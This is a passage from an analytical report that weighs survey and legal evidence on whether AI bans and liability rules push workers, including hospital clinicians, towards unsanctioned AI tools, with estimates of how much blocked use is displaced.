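It is also unclear whether people who keep using AI under restrictions use it less often. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 European workers who used ChatGPT for work, apparently in early 2024. Some of their employers restricted AI tools, and others taught staff about the risks. The study found no sign that the type of policy affected how people used ChatGPT. This might mean that restrictions don't change the habits of those who ignore them. But the survey included only users, so it missed anyone who had stopped because of a ban, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

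### How much blocked use comes back

The Danish survey is the best basis for a rough estimate of the displacement share. About 60 in 100 workers would use a chatbot without a ban, and about 20 report having used one under a ban. If all 60 would have used an approved tool and all 20 are breaking the ban, the displacement share is a third. This estimate changes a good deal if either assumption is wrong. In the table, each row after the first changes one assumption, using invented numbers.

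| Assumption about 100 workers | Sanctioned users the ban blocks | Users it pushes to unsanctioned tools | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the survey figures at face value | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 would have used unapproved tools anyway | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 10 of the 20 used a chatbot only before the ban | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| Another 10 are breaking the ban but deny it | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Their work suits chatbots less, so only 40 would use one without a ban | 40 | 20 | 50% |

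Combining assumptions gives more extreme results. If 10 of the 20 had stopped when the ban began, and the other 10 would have used unapproved tools anyway, the ban displaced nobody. If another 10 are hiding their use and only 40 would have used a chatbot without the ban, the share is 75%. The survey can't rule out either result, but each requires several errors in the same direction.

A range of about 15% to 50% therefore seems reasonable for office workers and general chatbots. This is a share of people. The share of AI use could be lower if secret users use AI less often. The range could be higher for people who depend heavily on AI, such as the blind programmers, and lower for tools that need access to the employer's own systems. AI tools have become much more capable since the Danish survey in late 2024, so employees now lose more by obeying a ban, which probably raises the share.

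Even the top of this range is well below the 100% displacement that would occur if bans simply moved AI use out of sight. At a displacement share of 50%, a ban increases the total harm from AI only if each unsanctioned use does more than twice as much harm as a sanctioned one. At 15%, it would have to do nearly seven times as much.

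## What workplace surveys say about unsanctioned use and its causes

The third view is that the law has little to do with unsanctioned use. Free chatbots are useful and familiar, official tools arrive late or work badly, and many employers have no clear policy. If those are the causes, staff would behave much the same under strict liability, negligence or no liability. The consultancy KPMG, for example, calls unsanctioned use "a symptom of deeper friction" between what employees need and the AI their employer provides.

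The best evidence for this view from researchers with no commercial interest is a survey funded by the German labour ministry. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,410 interviews from the second half of 2024, weighted to represent German employees. It found that 64% used AI at work, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced their main AI tool. Out of 100 employees, about 21 mainly used a tool from their employer, 43 mainly used one they had found themselves, and 36 used no AI. *Employees Use AI*, a summary by ZEW, one of the research institutes involved, concludes that firms are lagging behind what their staff want.

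An employer may approve of a tool it didn't introduce, so the 43 could include someone whose manager suggested trying ChatGPT. This group also used AI less. Only 23% worked with it "often" or "always", compared with 45% of people whose main tool came from their employer, so Germany's frequent users were split about evenly between the two groups.

### Why the estimates range from 27% to over 80%

Results vary widely among surveys that ask more directly about unapproved tools. The password-manager company 1Password found in *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) that 27% of employees had used an unapproved tool. BlackFog, which sells security products, found 49%, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). The news site Cybernews found 59%, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools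 raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports 71%, and SC World reports that UpGuard, another security company, found more than 80%.

Other surveys used slightly different questions. The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) asked about breaking the employer's rules. Lenovo measured AI use outside the IT department's oversight, as reported in Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

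| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 2025 | Security software | 5,200 knowledge workers in six countries | Having used AI applications their company had not bought or approved | 27% |
| Lenovo, in Human Resources Director, December 2025 to January 2026 | Computers and IT services | 6,000 employees of organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in 12 countries | Using AI outside IT oversight | A fifth to a third |
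| Thomson Reuters, in Zimick, 2026 | AI tools for professionals | Corporate tax, legal and compliance professionals | Actively using unsanctioned tools | 36% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | Consulting | Employees who use AI, within a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries | Ever having used AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | 44% |
| BlackFog, in IT Brief New Zealand, published January 2026 | Security software | 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with over 500 staff | Using AI tools their employer had not approved | 49% |
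| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | Cybersecurity news and reviews | Over 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools their company had not formally approved | 59% |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Workplace AI | 2,003 UK employees | Having used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% ever, 51% weekly |
| UpGuard, in SC World, July to August 2025 | Security software | 1,020 US and UK employees | Using unapproved AI tools | Over 80% ever, 50% regularly |

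Some of the difference between the survey figures comes from the period each question covers. Someone who tried ChatGPT on one work email in 2023 and never used it again counts towards Microsoft's 71% but not its 51%.

KPMG's 44% is a share of employees who use AI at work. Since 27% of all employees never do, it would be about 32% of all employees. The figure also measures something different from unsanctioned use. It includes an employee who pastes customer data into an approved chatbot against the rules, but may not include one who uses a free chatbot at a company with no AI rules.

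Some surveys also count much more than chatbots as "AI". In KPMG's survey, 45% of the employees who use AI said they used voice assistants such as Siri or Google Assistant for work. Few employers have formally approved Siri, so an employee who asks it to set a meeting reminder could count as an unsanctioned user. The German survey also covered translation tools and speech recognition.

Some samples probably contain too many keen AI users. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) drew on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and found that only 12% used generative AI for their job in 2024. It also cites surveys in which the share of American workers using generative AI rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% by early 2026. The share using unapproved AI can't be higher than the share using any AI, so the figures of 59% from Cybernews and over 80% from UpGuard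 can't describe the whole workforce unless those surveys counted much more than generative AI. UpGuard found its employees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they may be more comfortable with new software than most workers.

The surveys' sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. Security companies can sell more software if unsanctioned use seems alarming, and Microsoft benefits if employers buy its approved assistant. Nexos.ai, which promotes the Cybernews figures in Pressat's *The AI approval paradox*, sells an AI platform to businesses. But sponsorship can't explain all the variation in the figures, because 1Password sells security software and published one of the lowest.

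Some of the disagreement between surveys remains unexplained. In 2025, 1Password found that 28% of British employees had used unapproved AI tools, while Microsoft found that 71% had, even though both counted anyone who had ever done so. Given such gaps, the surveys support only a rough estimate that perhaps a fifth to a half of office workers use AI without approval.

### The reasons staff give

Employees mostly say they use unapproved tools for convenience. In Microsoft's survey, 41% said they used consumer AI tools because they were used to them in their personal life, while 28% said their company didn't provide an approved option. 1Password asked 1,709 employees why they had downloaded apps of any kind without checking with IT. They mainly cited convenience and productivity, and very few said they hadn't known they were supposed to ask. In a survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), experienced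 clinicians most often cited faster workflows.

Deadlines also tempt staff to use unsanctioned tools. In BlackFog's survey, 60% agreed that these tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Zimick reports that 58% of corporate tax and legal professionals feel pressure from clients or colleagues to adopt AI faster, and blames companies for moving too slowly.

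About half of respondents in the Cybernews survey said their employer provided or approved AI tools, but only a third of the people using those tools said the tools fully met their needs. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools and 31% said it provided no training. When the software company ManageEngine asked employees what would help, 66% recommended clear, fair and practical policies and 63% recommended official tools suited to their tasks, according to APMdigest.

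Employers' fear of liability isn't among the reasons reported in these surveys, which is unsurprising because most employees wouldn't know about it. A doctor can see that the hospital hasn't supplied an AI scribe, but may not know whether the lawyers objected, the money ran out or nobody had arranged it. KPMG found that 83% of people weren't aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country.

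Liability may be why some staff have no approved tool, so when they give that as their reason for using unapproved ones, it is weak evidence that the causes lie elsewhere. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 100 doctors use unapproved apps, 14 of them because the hospital offers nothing else. If lawyers had stopped the hospital from approving a tool for seven of those 14, legal caution would have contributed to those seven doctors' use of unapproved apps, even though none of them mentioned it. Some of the seven might have used their own apps anyway, so the true effect could be smaller.

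A survey taken under one set of laws can't show whether changing the liability rule would raise or lower unsanctioned use. If strict liability raised it from 45% to 50% of staff, a survey taken afterwards would find 50%, and nearly everyone would still say the tools were convenient. The reasons staff give show that unsanctioned use has many causes besides law, so changing the liability rule would be unlikely to eliminate it.

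Employers, unlike their staff, do mention the law. Nick Tripp, Duke University's chief information security officer, told 1Password that agreements with AI companies offer some legal protection, but if someone uses a tool not covered by one, "there's no protection for us". This gives Duke a legal reason to move staff onto an approved tool, as supporters of employer liability would expect.

### When nobody refused the tool

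Much of the unsanctioned use in these surveys doesn't seem to follow an employer's refusal, and managers often know about it. Werner reports in *Shadow AI at Work* that 57% of the people using unapproved tools in the Cybernews survey said their direct managers knew and supported this, and another 16% said their managers were indifferent. Only 10% of all employees said their company strictly prohibited such use, while 16% said it actively encouraged it. Since 59% of employees used unapproved tools, those under a strict ban could make up at most about a sixth of users, even if all of them had broken it. The other users may have faced milder restrictions.

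If a manager encourages staff to use a tool that IT has never approved, it's debatable whether the use is unsanctioned. It is still a problem for oversight, because the organisation doesn't know where its data is going. The manager's encouragement also suggests that fear of lawsuits has little influence on the managers closest to the work, who may care more about their team's output than about legal costs that another department would pay.

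Executives seem to be among the most frequent users of unapproved AI tools. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports that 93% of executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used them, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals. According to CIO Dive, more than two-thirds of senior executives in a survey by CalypsoAI, an AI security company, said they would use AI to make their job easier even if it broke company policy. HR Dive reports that UpGuard also found executives the most likely to use unapproved tools regularly, but that middle managers and junior staff were more likely to have used them at all.

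A survey of about 1,000 people is unlikely to include many executives, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The pattern is still hard to reconcile with the critics' argument, because executives have more power than anyone else to get a tool approved. Refusals are therefore an unlikely explanation for their unsanctioned use, and a more plausible one is that nobody checks on them.

Employers that promote AI also have unsanctioned use, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. 1Password found that 73% of employees were encouraged to use AI for some of their work and that 27% had used unapproved tools. These figures don't prove that the two groups overlap, because the 27% who used unapproved tools could in principle be the same 27% who weren't encouraged to use AI. That is very unlikely, but to rule it out, researchers need to report unapproved use separately for employers that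 encourage AI and those that don't.

### Staff who don't know the rules

Some employees don't know what their company's AI policy says, so they can't be defying it. In KPMG's survey, 56% of employees who use AI had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. 1Password found that 16% of ordinary knowledge workers thought their company had no policy on generative AI, and another 11% didn't know what the policy was. Among IT and security professionals, the figures were 6% and 1%.

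Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, found more widespread confusion at a software company. Between July and September 2026, an employee interviewed colleagues about their use of AI, and 65 answered a question about company policy. Of these, 41 weren't aware of any policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and only six said they knew the policy and followed it. The form had no option for knowing the policy and breaking it, so the study can't show how common deliberate violations were. The sample was also limited to people who were available and willing to talk.

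Frequent users of AI at the company were nearly as unsure of the rules on AI as everyone else. Of the 36 who used it most, 31 didn't know of a policy or were unclear about it, compared with 28 of the other 29. An employer could presumably reduce this kind of unsanctioned use by explaining its rules, whatever the liability law.

Explaining the rules may not be enough to prevent unsanctioned use. UpGuard found that employees who said they understood the security requirements for AI were more likely to use unapproved tools regularly. The company thinks knowing about the risks makes people confident enough to rely on their own judgement. Heavy users of AI may also pay more attention to the rules, in which case training wouldn't be making anyone less careful.

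### What the surveys show about bans

In KPMG's survey, 67% of AI users whose employer had banned generative AI admitted to breaking rules or uploading sensitive material. The share was 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% among people who didn't know whether there was a policy, and 33% where there was none. KPMG concludes that outright bans may be ineffective.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the 67% leaves out everyone who obeyed the ban and stopped using AI. Suppose a ban covers 100 workers, of whom 70 stop using AI and 30 carry on. If 67% of those 30 admit to breaking the rules, that is about 20 of the original 100, the same rate as under a ban in the Danish survey. KPMG's figure is therefore compatible with a ban that most people obey. The low figure for workplaces without a policy isn't evidence of better behaviour either, since their staff have fewer rules to break.

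In KPMG's survey, 14% of employees who never use AI at work (about 4% of all employees) said this was partly because AI tools weren't approved or allowed. Far more non-users (58%) said AI wasn't helpful or necessary for their work.

Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees, reports that 45% of employees find workarounds when their employer restricts AI and that 48% would keep using it after a ban, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026). These figures don't directly measure displacement to unsanctioned tools, because Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders, who can only guess what employees would do. Some of its evidence may not be new. It reports that 69% of senior leaders and 37% of frontline staff put speed before security, the same percentages that BlackFog had published in January for top executives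 and administrative staff.

Questions about hypothetical bans also tend to overlook people who would quit. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, one blind or low-vision software professional whose employer allowed AI said, "I won't work at a company that doesn't use GenAI". Losing such a person over a ban harms the employer but doesn't increase unsanctioned use.

### Regulated industries

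If legal risk drives staff to unsanctioned tools, such use should be more common in heavily regulated industries. CalypsoAI's *Insider AI Threat Report*, which surveyed American office workers, seems at first to support this. In finance, 60% admitted to breaking AI rules, and in health care only 55% said they followed their organisation's AI policy. Across all industries, about half said they did or would use AI against company policy, according to the National Law Review's *Rogue AI Usage and High Risk Data Processing Runs Rampant*.

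These figures aren't really comparable, because the all-industry figure includes people who were merely willing to break the rules. Banks also tend to have more rules, so the same behaviour is more likely to break one. HR Dive reports that UpGuard found consistently high unapproved use in finance, IT, manufacturing and health care, which gives no sign that the more regulated industries stand out.

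Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' internet traffic, found that the share of AI users in financial services who used personal AI apps fell from 76% to 36% in a year, while the share using tools managed by their employer rose from 33% to 79%. Across all industries, the use of personal apps fell less, from 78% to 47%. Financial services is heavily regulated, yet it reduced the use of personal apps faster than average, apparently by giving staff employer-managed tools instead.

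Netskope's data also help show whether approved tools replace personal ones. The share of finance workers switching between the two rose from 9% to 15%, which Netskope takes as a sign that official tools still need to be more convenient. But far more people had an official tool by then. Among those who used one, the share who also used a personal app fell from about 27% (9 out of 33) to 19% (15 out of 79). Most people with an official tool seem to have used only that, at least where Netskope could see their activity.

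This last condition matters because a banker who switched to a personal phone would drop out of the data and seem to have obeyed the rules. Such switching seems unlikely to explain most of the change, given how many people started using official tools. Banks also face legal pressure mainly from regulators, not from strict liability, so the figures show only that banks can move quickly to supervised AI under tight regulation.

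The German survey allows a similar comparison for public services, where Arntz and colleagues found that employers were slower to introduce AI. They suggest that regulation, institutional constraints and a lack of readiness may explain this. Their published averages imply roughly the following pattern:

| Out of 100 employees | Public services | Other employers |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly use an AI tool their employer introduced | 15 | 24 |
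| Mainly use another AI tool | 45 | 42 |
| Use no AI | 41 | 33 |

Public employers had introduced the main AI tool for about nine or ten fewer employees in every 100. If staff had replaced all of these missing tools with their own, the use of other tools would have been nine or ten points higher. It was only about three points higher, and most of the gap was people who used no AI. Taken literally, this is a displacement share of about a quarter, which is within the 15% to 50% range suggested by the Danish survey. This estimate is crude because a three-point gap could be due to chance and public employees do different jobs, some of which have less use for AI.

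### Countries with different laws

In 1Password's survey, unapproved AI use hardly varied by country, ranging from 25% in the United States to 30% in Singapore, with Germany and France at 27% and the UK at 28%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. National differences were much larger for unapproved software in general. In France, 33% of employees had downloaded an app without IT approval, compared with 55% in Singapore.

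The similar figures for AI fit the view that staff everywhere are responding to the same free tools. They would be stronger evidence for that view if the countries had different rules for employers. But none of the British, European or American laws described earlier makes an employer strictly liable for AI that it only uses, so comparing these countries can't show what such a rule would do.

Comparing more countries would bring in other problems. In Henseke's data, the share of workers using generative AI ranged from under 3% in some European countries to about a quarter in others. Workers in jobs suited to AI were more likely to take it up in countries with more computer use and workplace training. A country with strict laws might have little unsanctioned use simply because few people there use AI.

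The German survey already links employees to their workplaces, so researchers could learn more by using a future round to ask employers whether they had turned down an AI tool on legal advice. The researchers could then check whether staff at those workplaces used more of their own tools afterwards than staff at similar workplaces that had approved one.

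## Malpractice risk and unsanctioned AI in hospitals

Hospitals are the best place to study the whole chain from liability to unsanctioned AI use. Patients can sue doctors and the hospitals that employ them, hospitals decide which tools staff may use, and clinicians have reported in several surveys whether they use AI without approval. Malpractice law rests mostly on negligence, so evidence from hospitals can't show what strict liability would do. But if fear of lawsuits pushes staff towards unsanctioned tools in any field, it should do so in medicine.

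### Following or rejecting an AI's advice

A doctor generally has to provide the standard of care, meaning the treatment a competent doctor would give in the same circumstances. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, asked where this leaves a doctor whose AI system recommends a treatment. They considered eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. In four of them the patient gets the right treatment and has nothing to sue over. The other four end in an injury:

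| The AI recommends | Its advice is | The doctor | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it and gives something else | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | No |
| Something else | Right | Rejects it and gives standard care | No |
| Something else | Wrong | Follows it | Yes |

On this account, doctors are liable only when they depart from standard care, whatever the AI advised. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual dose that has an 80% chance of being right for the patient, and the standard dose is right otherwise. Following the advice is less likely to injure the patient than rejecting it (20% versus 80%), but the doctor would have to pay damages only for an injury caused by following it. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes" (quoted in AuntMinnie's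 *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). They objected that this encourages doctors to waste much of AI's value.

That would be a kind of over-avoidance, but it does little to explain unsanctioned use. The doctor in the example already has an AI system and is afraid to act on its advice. A phone app that recommended the same unusual dose would offer no more legal protection.

According to MedTech Dive, Price and colleagues thought AI might eventually become part of the standard of care, and a doctor who ignored the AI could then be considered careless. Some doctors already see legal risk in both using AI and disagreeing with it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a set of interviews about psychiatry, one doctor asked of AI-supported decisions, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Others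 worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI, for example after a tool for predicting suicide had flagged a patient.

An AI scribe doesn't recommend treatment, so its user faces only the ordinary question of whether they checked the note with reasonable care.

For hospitals, the first step of the critics' claim has some support. Medical Economics (2025) reports that doctors and health systems carry most of the liability for medical AI, while manufacturers are comparatively sheltered. *Intersection of artificial intelligence and medicine* argues that under malpractice law, hospitals cannot predict when they will be liable for harm from AI. A hospital's lawyers could reasonably see that uncertainty as a reason not to use AI.

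### What mock jurors thought

Price and colleagues described legal doctrine, but American juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might respond. In March 2020, the researchers recruited a representative sample of American adults, who each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, where a higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

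Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023 and with doctors at four German university hospitals in 2023 and 2024. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often settle whether care was good enough.

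| What the AI advised and the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised standard dose; doctor gave it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Advised high dose; doctor gave it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Advised high dose; doctor gave standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Advised standard dose; doctor gave high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

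The most informative comparison is between the first and third rows, where the doctor gave the standard dose and the patient came to harm. Americans in 2020 rated the doctor 1.2 points lower when the AI had advised the high dose. The gap was 0.4 points among Americans in 2023, 0.3 among German adults, and 0.2 among German doctors, though this last gap could be chance. So ignoring an AI can make a doctor look less reasonable even when the doctor gives standard care.

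Rejecting unusual advice doesn't give a doctor much legal protection either. Americans in 2020 thought it slightly more reasonable to accept the high dose than to reject it, and the three later groups saw no meaningful difference. Tobia and colleagues concluded that malpractice law may encourage doctors to follow AI.

This weakens the argument that fear of lawsuits makes doctors ignore AI, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital is legally safer without it. Advice that a doctor rejected could help a patient win a lawsuit, and a hospital that never bought the system would have no such advice on record. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals might consider this when deciding whether to supply AI, but they warn against concluding that hospitals should avoid it, because none of their participants read about a doctor who had no AI.

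Neither experiment tested unsanctioned use. Participants in both read that the AI was the hospital's own routine system, and those in the 2020 experiment also read that it had all the relevant regulatory approvals. Jurors might be much less forgiving of a doctor who got the dose from a chatbot on a personal phone. If so, doctors would have a legal reason to want an approved tool.

Real trials also differ from both experiments in that jurors hear experts from each side and discuss the case with one another. Of the 2,060 people who finished their study, Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 for failing comprehension checks, though they got similar results with everyone included. It isn't known how much a rating of 4.5 instead of 5.8 would change the chance of losing a lawsuit.

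### Adoption without clear liability rules

American doctors have taken up AI quickly despite the legal uncertainty. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of doctors said they used AI for at least one listed purpose, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, though the list of purposes grew from 15 to 17. The survey is widely summarised as showing a rise from 38% to 81%, but the 81% includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

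Most of this use is not much like the cancer treatment in the experiments. The most common purpose was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), while 28% used AI to document visits or billing and 17% to assist with diagnosis. Doctors may have started with the uses that carry the least legal risk, as Price and colleagues would expect, but chatbots are also most convenient for these tasks.

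The survey asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much they would increase trust in AI and the likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks came first, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of doctors put them at the top. Random ranking would have given each action an average of 4.0 and put it first about 14% of the time. Liability therefore matters to doctors, but the options were all regulatory, so they could not answer that training or money mattered more.

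Doctors were also asking for clear rules, which need not be lenient. If a law made hospitals strictly liable for AI, doctors would know exactly who pays. This might reassure them while making hospitals more cautious.

Only one question in the survey distinguishes approved from unapproved tools. In it, 71% of doctors were at least somewhat concerned about patient privacy when using tools their institution didn't provide, compared with 42% when using institutional tools. This suggests many doctors would prefer an approved tool if they had a good one.

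Some hospitals supplied an approved tool early. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes an American children's hospital that launched its own chatbot in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. Consumer chatbots had spread rapidly, and the hospital wanted one that could handle patient data within HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. In IT Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026), Jessica Lamb, a healthcare partner at the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that most healthcare organisations now have an approved language model. She considers unsanctioned use much less of a problem as a result. McKinsey's clients are probably better resourced than the average clinic, but her account is still the opposite of what the critics' second step predicts.

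Hospitals that do hold back may have other reasons. Andy Fanning, who runs the healthcare company Optura, blamed years of tight technology budgets in the same article. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, mention legal risk but give more attention to public trust. They point to the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir supplies. NHS England credits the platform with about 110,000 additional patients treated in operating theatres. Yet roughly 60,000 people withdrew their records from national data sharing over about four months in 2026, and a minister linked the withdrawals to press coverage of Palantir. A hospital could sensibly move slowly to avoid a similar reaction, even if nobody could sue it.

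### How many clinicians use unapproved tools

In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer surveyed 256 clinicians and 262 administrators at American hospitals and health systems. It found that 40% had come across an unapproved AI tool at work but hadn't used it, and another 17% had used one. The company, which sells a competing AI product for clinicians, combined these figures in its headline that 57% had "encountered or used" such a tool. This obscures the more encouraging finding that most of them hadn't used one.

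Almost half of those who had used an unapproved tool did so to work faster. About a third said their organisation had no approved tool, or that the approved one couldn't do what they wanted. Curiosity was a reason for 26% of the clinicians and 10% of the administrators. These percentages are based on only about 38 clinicians and 50 administrators who admitted to using unapproved tools, so the 26% is about ten clinicians.

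Administrators were slightly more likely than clinicians to have used an unapproved tool (19% against 15%), though the gap could be due to chance. They were also much more likely to have helped write their organisation's AI policies (30% against 9%), so the group more involved in writing the rules was apparently no better at following them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, one in ten respondents had used an unapproved tool for direct patient care, more than half of those who had used one at all.

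Figures from other surveys are much higher. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* describes a survey in which 58% of front-line staff had used generic, free AI tools for work in the previous month. Staff may be more willing to report using a free tool than an unauthorised one, and some employers may have allowed the free tools.

*Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (Pungitore and Mosier, 2026) reports the most extreme result. It surveyed staff and students at an Arizona medical school and its partner hospital in May and June 2026. Of the 44 who completed the survey, 43 had used AI from outside the institution for work in the previous six months. But the survey went to about 2,000 people, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to answer. The replies alone show only that at least 43 of the 2,000 used such tools. The survey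 also counted AI answers in Google searches and help with writing emails, which few people would call a breach of hospital rules.

The Arizona study is more useful for showing what an approved tool can't do. The institution supplied a tool that drafted clinical notes, but all 43 used outside AI for other tasks. Twenty-eight had used a general chatbot, and 28 had used a tool for diagnosis or clinical decisions. An approved scribe gives doctors an alternative to scribe apps on their phones, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants a second opinion on a rare disease.

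Some evidence suggests that managing AI well reduces unsanctioned use. In the survey Becker's covers, front-line staff were 30% less likely to use unsanctioned AI weekly at organisations with mature AI governance. TechTarget's *As genAI usage increases, health data exposure concerns rise* reports that Netskope saw use of personal AI apps in health care fall over a year in which organisations took steps to curb it. Neither result separates the effect of supplying good tools from that of blocking bad ones, and Netskope's data don't cover personal phones.

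Vectra AI's *Shadow AI explained* says unauthorised use fell by 89% after a health system provided approved tools, citing Healthcare Brew. The February 2026 article in Healthcare Brew's sister publication, IT Brew, doesn't contain that figure. Vectra AI, which sells security software, doesn't identify the health system or a study, so the 89% shouldn't count as evidence that providing approved tools reduces unauthorised use.

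### Swedish doctors and the medical device rules

The fullest account of what doctors do with unsanctioned AI comes from Sweden, where Petersson and colleagues analysed written survey answers from 357 doctors. Between December 2023 and January 2024, a polling company invited 557 doctors who already used AI at work, and about 64% completed the survey. The company paid each respondent about $148.

In the survey, the researchers asked doctors how AI had changed their work, which tasks it could make easier, what had influenced their decision to use it and what hindered its use. They hadn't planned to study unsanctioned use, but while sorting the answers they were surprised to find doctors describing tools that nobody had approved, and they restarted the analysis to examine this. Most of these doctors used ChatGPT through personal accounts on their own devices.

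The researchers grouped the purposes into four categories:

- **Clinical decisions.** Doctors used ChatGPT as a colleague who could give a second opinion, especially on rare diseases and puzzling symptoms. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results without identifying details, and got back a list of possible diagnoses.
- **Administration.** One doctor put information from complex radiology reports into ChatGPT to produce letters that patients could understand.
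- **Research and professional development.** Doctors used it to keep up with new findings in their field.
- **Curiosity.** Several had programmed their own tools to see what AI could do.

The study counted a tool as unsanctioned only if it also lacked the safety assessment for medical devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this assessment for software intended for diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment, and ChatGPT hadn't passed it. Petersson and colleagues therefore regard using it for diagnosis as a regulatory violation, while its use for administration or research is mostly a grey area governed by employers' rules. The claim about diagnosis is debatable, because the regulation depends on what software is intended for, and general chatbots aren't sold as medical devices. Rader and Brownstein compare the practice to prescribing a drug for a purpose its label doesn't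 cover, which doctors have long done.

The device rules offer an alternative to the critics' explanation for why doctors had no approved chatbot. A Swedish hospital with no fear of lawsuits would still have had trouble approving ChatGPT for diagnosis, and replacing strict liability with negligence would not have changed that.

Swedish doctors also have less reason than American ones to fear being sued. Care providers must carry insurance that compensates patients for avoidable injuries, and patients don't have to prove negligence. The public bodies that run most hospitals still bear the cost of injuries, so they may be cautious about AI. But unsanctioned use doesn't depend on American-style malpractice suits.

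Petersson and colleagues think the practice persists partly because doctors save time and get immediate help with difficult cases, while much of the legal and security risk falls on their employer, often later. The doctor in the earlier example made a similar calculation about a banned app.

The study also suggests that restrictions may increase unsanctioned use when doctors find official systems unresponsive. This is close to the critics' third step, but it is inferred from theories about professions and organisations. The study didn't compare hospitals with and without bans, or the same doctors before and after one. It didn't try to count the doctors who used unapproved tools, and it left out anyone who had stopped using AI because of a ban.

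### How many of the four steps hold

In hospitals, only the first step is well supported. Medical AI exposes them to legal costs that they find hard to predict, although the mock-juror experiments suggest that a doctor can also increase legal risk by ignoring AI.

The second step may hold in some hospitals, but the evidence doesn't show that it usually does. AI use among American doctors nearly doubled in three years, and many hospitals responded to consumer chatbots by supplying their own. In its letter about AI scribes, NHS England did both warn about liability and restrict use, but the letter was aimed at products that failed national standards, so it isn't clear that the hospitals gave up anything useful.

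The Wolters Kluwer survey gives a rough sense of scale for the third step. If 17% of staff have used an unapproved tool and a third of them cite missing or inadequate approved ones, then about six in every 100 staff have used an unapproved tool and give that reason. If fear of liability explained half of those gaps in approved tools, it would have contributed to unsanctioned use by about three in 100. The half is a guess, and some people who said they wanted to work faster may also have lacked an approved tool. Still, liability would be a leading cause only if it explained far more of the gaps than budgets, slow procurement and device rules do.

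A hospital can't check notes or diagnoses that doctors produce through personal accounts on their own phones, which also supports part of the fourth step. These surveys don't measure whether patients come to more harm as a result.

Active-duty American personnel can't sue military doctors, and Frakes and Gruber used this rule to measure defensive medicine. Researchers could use it to test directly whether the risk of a lawsuit affects AI use, by checking whether doctors use approved AI tools less often, and their own AI tools more often, for patients who can sue.

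## Whether displaced use does more harm

The Danish survey suggests that bans push 15% to 50% of the AI use they block to unsanctioned tools. At the 50% rate, a ban increases the total harm from AI only if an unsanctioned use does more than about twice as much harm as a sanctioned one. At the 15% rate, it would have to do about seven times as much. No published study appears to have measured this ratio. The best clues come from studies of data breaches and from comparing what an employer can supervise in sanctioned and unsanctioned use.

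### What an employer can no longer supervise

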